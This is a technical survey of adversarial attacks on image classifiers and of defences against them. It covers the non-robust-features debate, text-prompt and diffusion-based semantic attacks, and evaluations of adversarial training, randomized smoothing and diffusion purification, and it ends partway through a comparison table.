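Papers on adversarial images use the word "semantic" in two senses. An attack may be called semantic because the picture keeps its meaning, so that people still give it the right label, or because the change itself can be put into words, such as "the car is now blue" or "there is fog". An attack can meet either condition without the other. Noise of 2/255 hardly ever changes what a photograph shows, but nobody can describe it. Turning a church into a tower changes the correct label, even though the change is easy to describe.

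The second sense matters to anyone who wants to learn from a classifier's mistakes. If fog causes errors, a developer can collect foggy photographs and test the classifier on them, but they can't design a similar test from a list of 150,528 small pixel changes.

### Noise that a network can learn from

Adversarial noise means nothing to people, but it may carry information that a classifier can use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely partly on features that predict the label well but can be reversed by small changes. A feature here is any function φ that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 for "cat" and y = −1 for "dog", a feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive. A useful feature is also robust if the average of y·φ(x + d) stays positive when an attacker picks the worst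 change d within the budget for each picture.

Suppose the average is 0.6 for a feature that measures ear shape and 0.7 for one that measures a faint texture. If noise can lower the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.5, the averages under attack are 0.4 and −0.8. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor ear shape over texture.

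Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial noise contains such features:

1. Choose a wrong target label for each training photograph.
2. Add noise, within a small budget, that makes an ordinary network return the target label.
3. Relabel the photograph with the target label, so that a picture of a cat may now carry the label "dog".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their right labels.

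One version used random target labels. The other gave each class one fixed wrong label, so a network that learned only the visible shapes would get almost every test photograph wrong. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and added a third kind of noise, explained below. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs, in per cent. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

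| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, Ilyas | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas | CIFAR-10, Crawford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, right labels | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Noise towards a random label | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.0 |
| Noise towards a fixed label | 43.7 | 64.4 | 33.4 |
| Non-transferring noise, random label | – | – | 11.3 |
| Non-transferring noise, fixed label | – | – | 7.8 |

No image used to train the new networks was labelled "dog" because it looked like a dog, yet the networks recognised many real dogs. The noise must therefore contain some pattern that also occurs in pictures of real dogs.

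This account could also explain transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile features from similar data, noise that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed labels. The original network's adversarial images more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these pictures.

### The replies

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that, with random labels, the noise can also shift robust features slightly towards the target label, so a network could learn a little from them. Ilyas and colleagues answered that using fixed labels controls for this, because the robust features then point to the wrong class.

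*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) reports that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without adversarial noise, which suggests that the new network may simply be copying the old one through its answers. Ilyas and colleagues largely accepted this description, but pointed out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. It must be learning features from the old one, and it could not become useful if the noise contained no useful features.

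The most important reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), constructed adversarial images that exploit faults in one particular classifier instead of patterns in the data. According to Crawford and colleagues, the attacker alters an image to push one network towards the target label while other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, keep the original label. This produces the non-transferring noise in the table, from which a new network learns almost nothing. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases, because they claim that fragile features cause adversarial images but do not rule out other causes.

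Crawford and colleagues then measured how common each kind is. For each successful adversarial image, they calculated how much the attack changed the average answer of four similar networks, then divided that change by the typical difference in the average answer between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the average answer about as much as replacing a picture of a real cat with one of a real dog would. A value near 0 means that the noise exploits a fault found only in the attacked network.

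With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of the successful images had a value below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Nearly all of the noise at 8/255, the budget that most papers use, therefore changes features that similar networks share. On an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful images were still below 0.1 at 8/255, and the share became small (3.5%) only at 32/255. The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

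The two kinds of noise also differ in how well they survive ordinary changes to the picture. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of PGD images kept their target label, but only 3.9% of the non-transferring images did. Most of the non-transferring images that lost their target label returned to their original one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to the word "useful". They made one set of pictures containing only the fragile features of an ordinary classifier, and another containing only the robust features of an adversarially trained one. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one using ordinary training with labels and three using the pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. They measured how much each network had learned by putting a simple classifier on top of it. In the worst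 of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy of natural pictures, and the fragile features gave 31%.

Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts for one kind of training. They apply a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues did, and they took the features from classifiers trained with labels, which favours that kind of training. Their result limits how general the features are, but it does not overturn the findings of the relabelling experiment.

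On either view, a small amount of noise leaves the image's correct label unchanged, but people have no word for what the noise changes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks use features people can't interpret, any explanation of their answers that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the networks do.

### When the label changes but the answer does not

Robust accuracy relies on the true label staying the same for every change within the budget. If a change within the budget alters the true label, a classifier can be wrong because it kept its original answer.

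Suppose the task is to tell broken lines from unbroken ones, and a picture has five pixels with values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Changing the middle pixel to 1 closes the gap, so the correct label changes from "broken" to "unbroken" at an L0 distance of 1. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout an L0 budget of 1 must be wrong about one of these two pictures. A standard robustness test would still count its answers as correct, because "broken" remains the correct label in the test after the change. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is safer because even the worst change leaves a visible gap (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7), but a budget of 0.5 allows the whole line to become grey.

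The usual noise budgets for photographs are far below this point. The danger is greater for edits and latent changes, which have no such limit. A classifier that kept its first answer for the warped 4 that began to look like a 9, or for the church that turned into a tower, might have been wrong. Training a classifier to ignore such changes would teach it to make mistakes.

### Which changes have names

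A short phrase can fully describe the simplest edits, such as "turned by 24 degrees" or "hue shifted by 120 degrees", and another person could use it to apply the same edit to another photograph. Short descriptions leave out more as the number of settings grows. A stAdv warp has two numbers for every pixel, and ReColorAdv's colour function has 49,152 numbers. "Warped" and "recoloured" describe the results accurately, but they omit nearly everything that determines whether the classifier fails.

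Even a complete description of a change may explain little. The angles that fool a network often lie in separate intervals, so someone who knows that 24 degrees works on one photograph still knows little about 20 degrees, or about another photograph. Naming the change is most informative if the same change causes errors on pictures the attacker never used.

The effect of changing a latent code depends on how the generator maps codes to images. Suppose a code has two numbers, the amount of fog in the picture is z₁ + z₂, and the angle of the animal is z₁ − z₂. Raising z₁ alone adds fog and turns the animal. To add fog alone, the attacker must raise both numbers equally, but a search that follows the loss is not constrained to do so. The face generators that Joshi and colleagues attacked avoid this problem because their designers made each number control one attribute.

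That solution has not spread far beyond faces. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Instruct2Attack* that GANs separate attributes poorly in complex photographs, except those of structured subjects such as faces and street views, and that latent changes are usually hard to interpret. People can still describe some results afterwards, such as the second aircraft that ACA added to a photograph. But the attacker didn't ask for an aircraft, and the description may miss the part of the change that fooled the classifier.

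### Searching over the words of a prompt

Zhu and colleagues claim that images from all three families often carry too little semantic information to show people how classifiers fail under natural conditions. The claim holds for noise and for most latent searches, but it is too strong for edits, since people can easily see what went wrong with a rotated photograph. Edits do offer only a limited range of changes, though. Before text-guided generators, an attacker who wanted to try fog, a different pose and a new background on any animal had no single set of controls for all three.

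Zhu and colleagues therefore search over the words of a text prompt. Their template fixes the animal and leaves slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The weather slot, for example, can be sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid. The generator is Midjourney, a commercial service that reveals no gradients, so they use a genetic algorithm, which breeds new prompts from the most successful old ones:

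1. Fill the slots at random to make 20 prompts, and generate pictures from each.
2. Score every prompt.
3. Draw pairs of prompts as parents, favouring high scores. Each child takes every word from one parent or the other.
4. Replace each word, with a probability of 1%, with another word for the same slot.
5. Select the prompts for the next generation, again favouring high scores, and strike two random words of the worst prompt from the word list.
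6. Repeat for up to eight generations.

The score of a prompt p is

F(p) = (share of its pictures that the classifier gets wrong) + 0.1 · (CLIP similarity)

The CLIP similarity compares the pictures with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", to stop the search from succeeding with pictures that contain no cat. The table shows the percentage of all generated pictures that ResNet-101 misclassified, averaged over ten animals. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, systematically covers combinations of words.

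| Prompts | Network trained on ImageNet | Network further trained on ten balanced animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("an image of a dog") | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Genetic search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

Random words alone raised the error rate about ninefold on the first network, so the unusual scenes in the template cause many errors before any search begins. Zhu and colleagues report 160 pictures per animal for each method, but the percentages for plain prompts are consistent with 120 pictures and those for random words with 400. The differences between methods are too large for this discrepancy to matter.

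### Does the picture show the animal?

Every success in that table assumes that the picture shows the animal named in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues ran the search with and without the CLIP term, and ten volunteers rated how strongly 50 adversarial images from each version showed the animal, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it. Without the term, the search evidently fooled the classifier largely by producing pictures in which people could barely see the animal either.

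This effect is surprisingly large for a term with so little weight. Similarities between 0 and 1 can add at most 0.1 to a score, while one more misclassified picture out of eight adds 0.125. Readers also can't tell from an average of 8.1 how many pictures didn't show the animal at all.

Wrong labels alone probably can't explain the main result. Suppose 30 of every 100 pictures showed no recognisable animal, and the classifier got all 30 wrong. About 55 errors would remain among the other 70 pictures, a rate of 79%. The rate for random words is more sensitive to wrong labels, since the same assumption would leave about 7 errors in 70.

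Images that the search found using a ResNet fooled eleven other classifiers 86% to 92% of the time. These transfer rates may be so high because the scenes are difficult for classifiers in general, but some of the pictures could also be ambiguous even to people.

### From frequent words to photographs

Zhu and colleagues examined 198 misclassified images from the most successful prompts to find out which words cause errors. "Green" appeared in 61.0% of the prompts, "stretching" in 53.3%, "two" in 50.5%, "foggy" in 46.3% and "wearing clothes" in 38.1%. Foggy and humid days together made up 81.8%, although they are two of the eight kinds of weather.

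These counts don't prove that each word causes errors. Prompts from a genetic search share ancestors, so a harmless word can become common because it appeared beside a harmful one. A word can also become common because its alternatives were randomly struck from the list. A better test is to put the frequent words into new prompts. Zhu and colleagues wrote 12 such prompts, generated 48 pictures, and found that ResNet-101 misclassified 72.9% of them. Prompts that the search found with Midjourney also produced error rates of 63% to 90% with six other text-to-image models.

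Zhu and colleagues then used phrases such as "a cat is stretching" to search the web for real photographs. ResNet-101 misclassified 21 of the 50 photographs found this way (42%), compared with 7 of 50 (14%) found using phrases with random words. The difference of 28 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11 to 45 points.

Wrong labels are a bigger concern here than with the generated pictures, because the labels appear to come from the search phrases. A search for a horse on a foggy day may return a field of fog with a dark patch in it. If 10 of the 21 errors were on photographs like that, removing them would leave 11 errors in 40, or 28%, and the sample would be too small to distinguish that reliably from 14%. The result is promising but tentative evidence that named conditions found with a generator also cause errors on real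 photographs, and confirming it would take a larger set with labels checked by people.

Some of the words also don't suit the aim of studying natural conditions. Horses stand in fog and cats stretch, but few animals are green or wear glasses, so a change with a clear name can still be absent from the images a classifier receives outside an attack.

### Language inside a latent search

Other attackers keep the latent search and use language to control it. Instruct2Attack, by Liu and colleagues, starts from a photograph and an instruction such as "make it snow", which GPT-4 can write automatically. It uses a diffusion model trained to edit pictures on instruction. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise as

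ε̂ = ε(∅, ∅) + s_I · α · [ε(I, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + s_T · β · [ε(I, L) − ε(I, ∅)]

where I is the photograph, L the instruction, and ∅ stands for leaving either of them out. The fixed numbers s_I and s_T set how closely the model follows the photograph and the instruction. In ordinary editing, α and β are both 1. The attacker instead gives every entry of the latent its own α and β between 0 and 1, and searches for values that fool the classifier.

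For example, suppose s_I is 1, s_T is 2, and the three predictions for one entry are 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with the photograph and 0.9 with both. Ordinary editing gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.3. Lowering β to 0.5 gives 0.9, so this part of the picture follows the instruction less closely. A further limit keeps the result perceptually similar to the photograph.

Liu and colleagues report that the attack reduced a Swin-L network's accuracy to 4.98%. At the time, this network led the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet, with a robust accuracy of 59.56%. The two figures measure accuracy under different threats, since the leaderboard tests networks against noise within a budget.

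The instruction describes the change that people see, but that change may not be what causes the classifier's error. When the instruction is "Make it snow", the attack also searches over α and β, which together have two adjustable numbers for every entry of the latent. Snow alone might not have changed the classifier's answer. Comparing the attack with an ordinary edit that follows the same instruction would separate the effect of the snow from that of the search.

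In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use language for the other sense of "semantic". Their attack, InSUR, needs only a description of the object, such as "realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and no photograph. It guides the denoising towards a picture that a surrogate classifier mislabels. At each step, it estimates the final picture by running a few coarse denoising steps ahead, which keeps the direction of the push against the classifier steadier.

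Because there is no original picture, Hu and colleagues need other evidence that the label is right. They have the generator make two similar pictures, one with the attack and one without, and limit the distance between them during denoising. They measure success only on pairs where the classifier labels the unattacked picture correctly. If there are 80 such pairs in 100, and the classifier mislabels the attacked picture in 48 of them, the success rate is 48/80, or 60%. This is stronger evidence than a prompt alone, although a classifier rather than a person confirms the label of the unattacked picture.

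They also ran a stricter test, in which the classifier's answer had to fall outside the image's broader category, such as "boat" for a canoe. Confusing two kinds of shark, for example, did not count as a success. The average success rate across six classifiers was 14 to 18 percentage points lower than in the ordinary test, depending on the surrogate. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it fell from 69.7% to 55.4%. A substantial part of an untargeted success rate on ImageNet can therefore come from confusions between similar classes.

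In Hu and colleagues' method, the text specifies the object but not how the image should change. As with other latent searches, the researchers named the changes after seeing the results. They found that the attack had added fog to a picture of a castle and altered the light on a jellyfish.

### Reusing an edit on new photographs

If a named change points to a general weakness, it should work on photographs that were not used in the search. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested this on a large scale. A language model that can see the photograph proposes three edits in words, one to the background, one to the weather and one to the materials or colours. An image editor applies them, and the target classifier's scores show which edit came closest to causing an error. The language model then refines the best idea and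 avoids what the others had in common. The attack also joins edits with "and", keeping a combination only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. It can query the classifier at most 100 times.

Across eight ImageNet classifiers, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images, and successful attacks needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The attacks it was compared with mostly add bounded noise, so its advantage comes from having more freedom to change the image as well as from a better search.

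To test reuse, Song, Go and Jung applied the same sentences to 50 new photographs from each of 430 classes. Edits found against a Swin network led eleven classifiers to misclassify an average of 43.4% of the 21,500 edited images. The edits worked less well on Swin itself (36.7%) than on ResNet-50 (49.5%), which suggests that they exploit something more general than the faults of one network.

The 43.4% needs a baseline, however, because it appears to include photographs that the classifiers already got wrong before the edit. The closest available is a version of the attack without the three kinds of edit, the feedback or the combinations, whose sentences led to an average error rate of 31.1%. The difference of about 12 points may still overstate how much better the full attack's sentences are. When a version found no successful sentence for a class, Song, Go and Jung counted all 50 photographs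 as failed attacks, which penalises the weaker version more.

The labels again depend on a machine, because the language model that proposes the edits also checks whether the main object is preserved and whether the result looks plausible. GPT-4o's misses in SCOOTER show that such a check can't replace human review. Song, Go and Jung did avoid one obvious error by not counting another ImageNet category as a wrong answer when a sentence mentioned it.

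### A fourth family, or a branch of the third?

Zhu and colleagues present their attack as a fourth type. In the notation used for the other families, it solves

maximise L(f(G(z, p)), y) over the prompt p, with z drawn at random

By this measure, prompt search is a branch of the latent-space family, because the generator G still keeps the picture plausible and the prompt is another of its inputs. It differs from the rest of the family in the size and form of its search space. If each of the seven slots had eight options, as the weather slot does, the attacker could choose among about two million prompts, whereas a latent code has thousands of continuous entries. Each prompt is also a sentence that someone can read and reuse.

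Attacks that use language don't form a separate family, because they use it in different ways. Song, Go and Jung start with a photograph and search for an instruction, so their attack is an image edit controlled by a sentence. Instruct2Attack and InSUR keep the words fixed and search among the numbers inside a diffusion model, so they belong with the latent attacks.

One version of Jiang and colleagues' APA shows where the border lies between the families. Like Zhu and colleagues' attack, it searches over the prompt, but it treats the prompt as a list of numbers that need not correspond to any words, so the resulting change has no name.

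## Which defences hold against which family

Researchers have designed most defences against adversarial images with pixel noise in mind. They have done much less testing of whether the main defence, adversarial training, also helps against recoloured, warped or generated images.

### Training on the worst picture in the budget

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the loss on the worst version of it that an attacker may make:

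minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over d in S of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, such as all d with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. The attacker looks for the change that gives the maximum loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the network to minimise that maximum. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph and 3.0 on the worst permitted version of it, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first network, while min-max training favours the second despite its higher loss on the unaltered photograph.

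The training loop follows directly:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their right labels.
2. Attack each picture with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights one step to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has to repeat the attack for every batch because each update of the weights changes which noise does the most harm. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. If the loss on the worst pictures were nearly zero, no attack within S could do much harm, including attacks not yet invented. But PGD only approximates the worst pictures, so training against it doesn't guarantee this protection.

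Basic PGD training gives much the same result now as it did in 2017. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. It classified 85.0% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 44.3% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had measured 87.1% and 44.0% for a network with PGD training. Gonçalves and colleagues' addition, which rescales the network's internal features, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.3%. Larger networks and more training data probably account for much of the progress beyond that. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures.

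### Robust accuracy in 2026 and what it costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models on the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard with ordinary networks. The following percentages cover the two most familiar settings, both with L-infinity budgets, and robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 30 |
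| Average robust accuracy | 53.4 | 46.7 |
| Highest robust accuracy | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Clean accuracy of that model | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model | 99.5 | 91.0 |

On ImageNet, the most robust model gets 21.2% of unaltered pictures wrong, and adversarial noise adds another 16.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 6.4% and 18.3 points.

An independent measurement supports the ImageNet figures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested a robust Swin-L, the same kind of transformer as the leader, on 1,000 photographs. They measured 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack, which differ from the ImageNet figures by well under the sampling error of about three points. The table above follows the text and tables of *VanillaBench*, which some of its figure captions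 contradict, for example by putting the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 64%. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

The gap to the best ordinary model, 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, reflects both adversarial training and other differences, such as some ordinary models having first learned from enormous outside collections of pictures. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison is firmer because it matched the design directly for all 30 models. On CIFAR-10, a direct match was possible for only 41 of 96 models, which lost 7.9 points on average.

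### Attacks that the network has not trained on

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked how far noise training carries over. They trained 48 networks, each against one or more attacks, and tested many of them on 100 ImageNet classes with six attacks meant to be new to the defender:

- **L1:** noise with a limit on the sum of all the changes.
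- **JPEG:** changes to the frequencies in which the JPEG format stores a picture.
- **Elastic:** a smoothed version of the stAdv warp.
- **Fog, snow and Gabor:** synthetic fog, snowflakes and striped patterns laid over the picture, with settings chosen to fool the network.

A network's score against each attack is its total accuracy over six attack strengths, divided by the total for networks trained against that attack and multiplied by 100. For example, if a network keeps 60% and 20% accuracy at two strengths where networks trained against the attack keep 80% and 40%, its score over those two strengths is 100 × 80/120, or about 67. The last column below is the average score over the six attacks.

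| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16/255 and L2 4,800 together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

The L2 budgets use the 0-to-255 scale, so 2,400 is a root-mean-square change of about 6 steps per pixel value. Noise training at 4/255 tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. But raising the training budget beyond 8/255 made the network better against L-infinity noise and worse against everything else. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network fits one kind of noise too closely. Part of the decline may reflect clean accuracy, which fell by about a sixth between 4/255 and 32/255, while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by a quarter.

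L2 training did better, and its gains extended to warps, snow and Gabor patterns, but barely to fog. Adding L-infinity noise to L2 training doubled the computation for almost no benefit. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved from 13.2 to 23.2 with AugMix, which mixes random edits of each training picture and uses no adversarial images. Its clean accuracy did not fall, so some protection against edits is possible without the usual loss of accuracy.

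A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* expanded the collection to nineteen non-Lp attacks, eighteen of them new.

### Averages and worst cases

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Three of the attacks add noise under L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets, and two change JPEG frequencies. A sixth can change any pixels as long as LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on network features, stays within a limit. The other three, ReColorAdv, stAdv and the elastic warp, are image edits.

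Like Kang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues score a model's accuracy against each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a specialist, a network trained on that attack. They report both the average score over all attacks and strengths and the lowest single score. For example, a model with 30% accuracy on one attack, where the specialist has 40%, and 2% on another, where the specialist has 50%, scores 75 and 4. Its average is 39.5 and its lowest score is 4.

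The highest average score was 67.8, for a network trained on three kinds of noise with extra data. The highest worst-case score was 3.3, so against at least one attack, every model kept at most about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy, an accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The worst case is a severe test, since it depends on a single result out of 180 and includes noise of up to 25/255, but it matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

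Warps were the hardest to resist. No model averaged more than 38.5 against the elastic attack or 50.4 against stAdv. When Dai and colleagues trained their own networks, adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. Longer training usually raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks did worse against the elastic warp.

The ranking leaves out hue shifts and rotations because these seemed much weaker than ReColorAdv and stAdv. The attack settings may explain this. The search used PGD, although for rotations a gradient search can do no better than one random guess. Each entry of the movement's matrix could also change by at most 0.1, which allows a turn of only about 6 degrees. When Engstrom and colleagues, and Hosseini and Poovendran, allowed larger changes, noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks kept less than 10% accuracy.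 The ranking may therefore omit two of the more damaging edits.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender can also keep the min-max loop and change the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues let the attacker in step 2 make any picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original:

max over x′ of L(f(x′), y), subject to LPIPS(x′, x) ≤ ε

An image within a small LPIPS distance of the original can contain faint noise, a slight warp or a mild recolouring, so one training run might protect against all three. During training, the attacker changes each pixel separately and never applies a warp or colour function. Testing the defence against those edits would therefore show whether it generalises.

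Perceptual training had mixed results in *MultiRobustBench*. One network trained this way had the best average of all 16 models against stAdv, at 50.4. Networks with perceptual training also took the first two places in the worst-case ranking, but their scores of 3.3 and 3.0 are so low that the ranking hardly matters. The first of them also used a regulariser that keeps the logits for different attacked versions of a picture close together. Both networks had a clean accuracy of only about 72%, while the noise-trained leader had 88.9% and a better average over the nine attacks.

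Perceptual training also has the weaknesses of the distance measure it uses. Repainting a car from red to blue may put the image well outside the distance limit, even though people would still call it a car. None of these tests included an attack that searches a generator's latent code.

### Certified defences

Testing an adversarially trained model shows only that known attacks failed, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof of robustness. The best-known certified defence is randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

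If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, the answer cannot change for any d with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The proof compares the clouds of noisy copies before and after the picture changes. Changing the picture by d moves the cloud by d, but if d is short compared with σ, the two clouds still overlap heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, p falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖d‖/σ), which is 0.75 for a change of length 0.3 and 0.5 for a change of length 0.64. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it covers attacks that nobody has tried. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead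 of certainty.

The guarantee covers only small hue shifts. Turning the red pixel (200, 60, 60) green, as in the earlier example, changes two channels by 0.55 each, an L2 distance of 0.78, so recolouring this one pixel already exceeds the radius of 0.64. If all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture have that red, the distance is about 25, and the certificate would cover a turn of only about 2 degrees on the colour wheel. The smoothed network may still classify the picture correctly after a larger turn, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

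A defender could randomise the hue instead of the pixels and obtain a certificate for hue shifts by the same reasoning, but that certificate would not cover noise or rotations. Neither certificate would cover pictures made from scratch, such as Song and colleagues' digits. The software also needs checking, since Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

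### Purifying pictures with a diffusion model

Adversarial training and smoothing apply to the classifier, while diffusion purification cleans the image first. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to hide the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild the image from what is left. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), the amount of noise is critical, because too little leaves the attack in place and too much erases the image's content.

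Purification should work better on noise than on an edit that looks natural, because a diffusion model pulls pictures towards the kind it was trained on. In the earlier example with four pixels, the plausible pictures were the multiples of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), which form a line. A purifier that replaces any picture with the nearest plausible one would remove more than 80% of the alternating noise pattern, because most of that pattern points away from the line. But if the attacker dims all four pixels in proportion, by moving the latent code from 1 to 0.8, the result is still on the line and the purifier changes nothing.

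In reported tests, DiffPure did better than earlier defences against both AutoAttack and stAdv, so purification can help against an image edit as well as noise. It can help against stAdv possibly because that attack moves each pixel separately, which may leave fine distortions that a diffusion model doesn't expect. According to the paper, DiffPure can't handle colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Its many denoising steps also make it too slow for real-time use.

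Purification's early scores against noise were too high. *DiffAttack* (2023), which shares its name with a latent-space attack but targets purification, attributes the failure of existing attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed for all the denoising steps, and the new noise in every run. Changes to the gradient compound over many steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% remains, while if each enlarges it by 10%, it grows to almost 14,000 times its original size.

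The *DiffAttack* paper reports a successful attack designed for these problems. Kassis and colleagues found that the defence collapsed with corrected gradients and more draws. According to Talluri, this happened even when the defender purified each picture several times and took a majority vote, and a separate evaluation called DiffHammer confirmed the result.

The number of draws also matters when an evaluator counts successes. Suppose an adversarial image fools the purified classifier on 40% of draws. A single-draw test will usually record a failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Talluri recommends testing with at least 50 draws.

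### Do robust models see what people see?

If adversarial training taught a network to recognise objects as people do, it should help against all three families. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images on which robust networks disagree. They took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For every pair, they searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, for an image that one network confidently classified as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. The evolutionary search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

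Sixty people chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture. Each network agreed with 48.6% to 51.3% of people's choices on pictures designed to target it. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled alike.

The 50% figure is partly a result of the design. The two networks compared on each picture gave opposite answers, so every choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the four networks had to average 50%. The result is still informative because no network stood out. A network that shared people's categories would have matched their choices most of the time, and in Reznik and colleagues' simulations such a network reached about 86% to 88%.

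Their second test avoids this constraint by running the same pictures through 17 other robust models from the leaderboard, none of which were used in the search. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

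The study's images come from a latent search, so it is close to the third family, but its percentages are not attack success rates. It used only eight classes and a choice between two labels. It also tested only robust models, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to human judgement than ordinary networks are. It does show that robustness within 4/255 of a photograph does little to determine how a network labels more distant pictures. Natural Color Fool's 92% success rate against a robust ImageNet classifier supports the same conclusion.

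### Defences and families compared

The percentages in the table come from different networks and attack strengths, so they indicate how good the evidence is but are not a ranking of the defences. Accuracy means accuracy under attack unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Noise | Image editing | Latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on noise | Partial: up to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (8/255) and 62% on ImageNet (4/255) | Uneven on CIFAR-10: up to 59% accuracy under ReColorAdv, but 6% to 8% under large rotations or hue shifts | Weak: a GAN search succeeded 85% of the time on MNIST, and diffusion attacks 43% to 45% on ImageNet |
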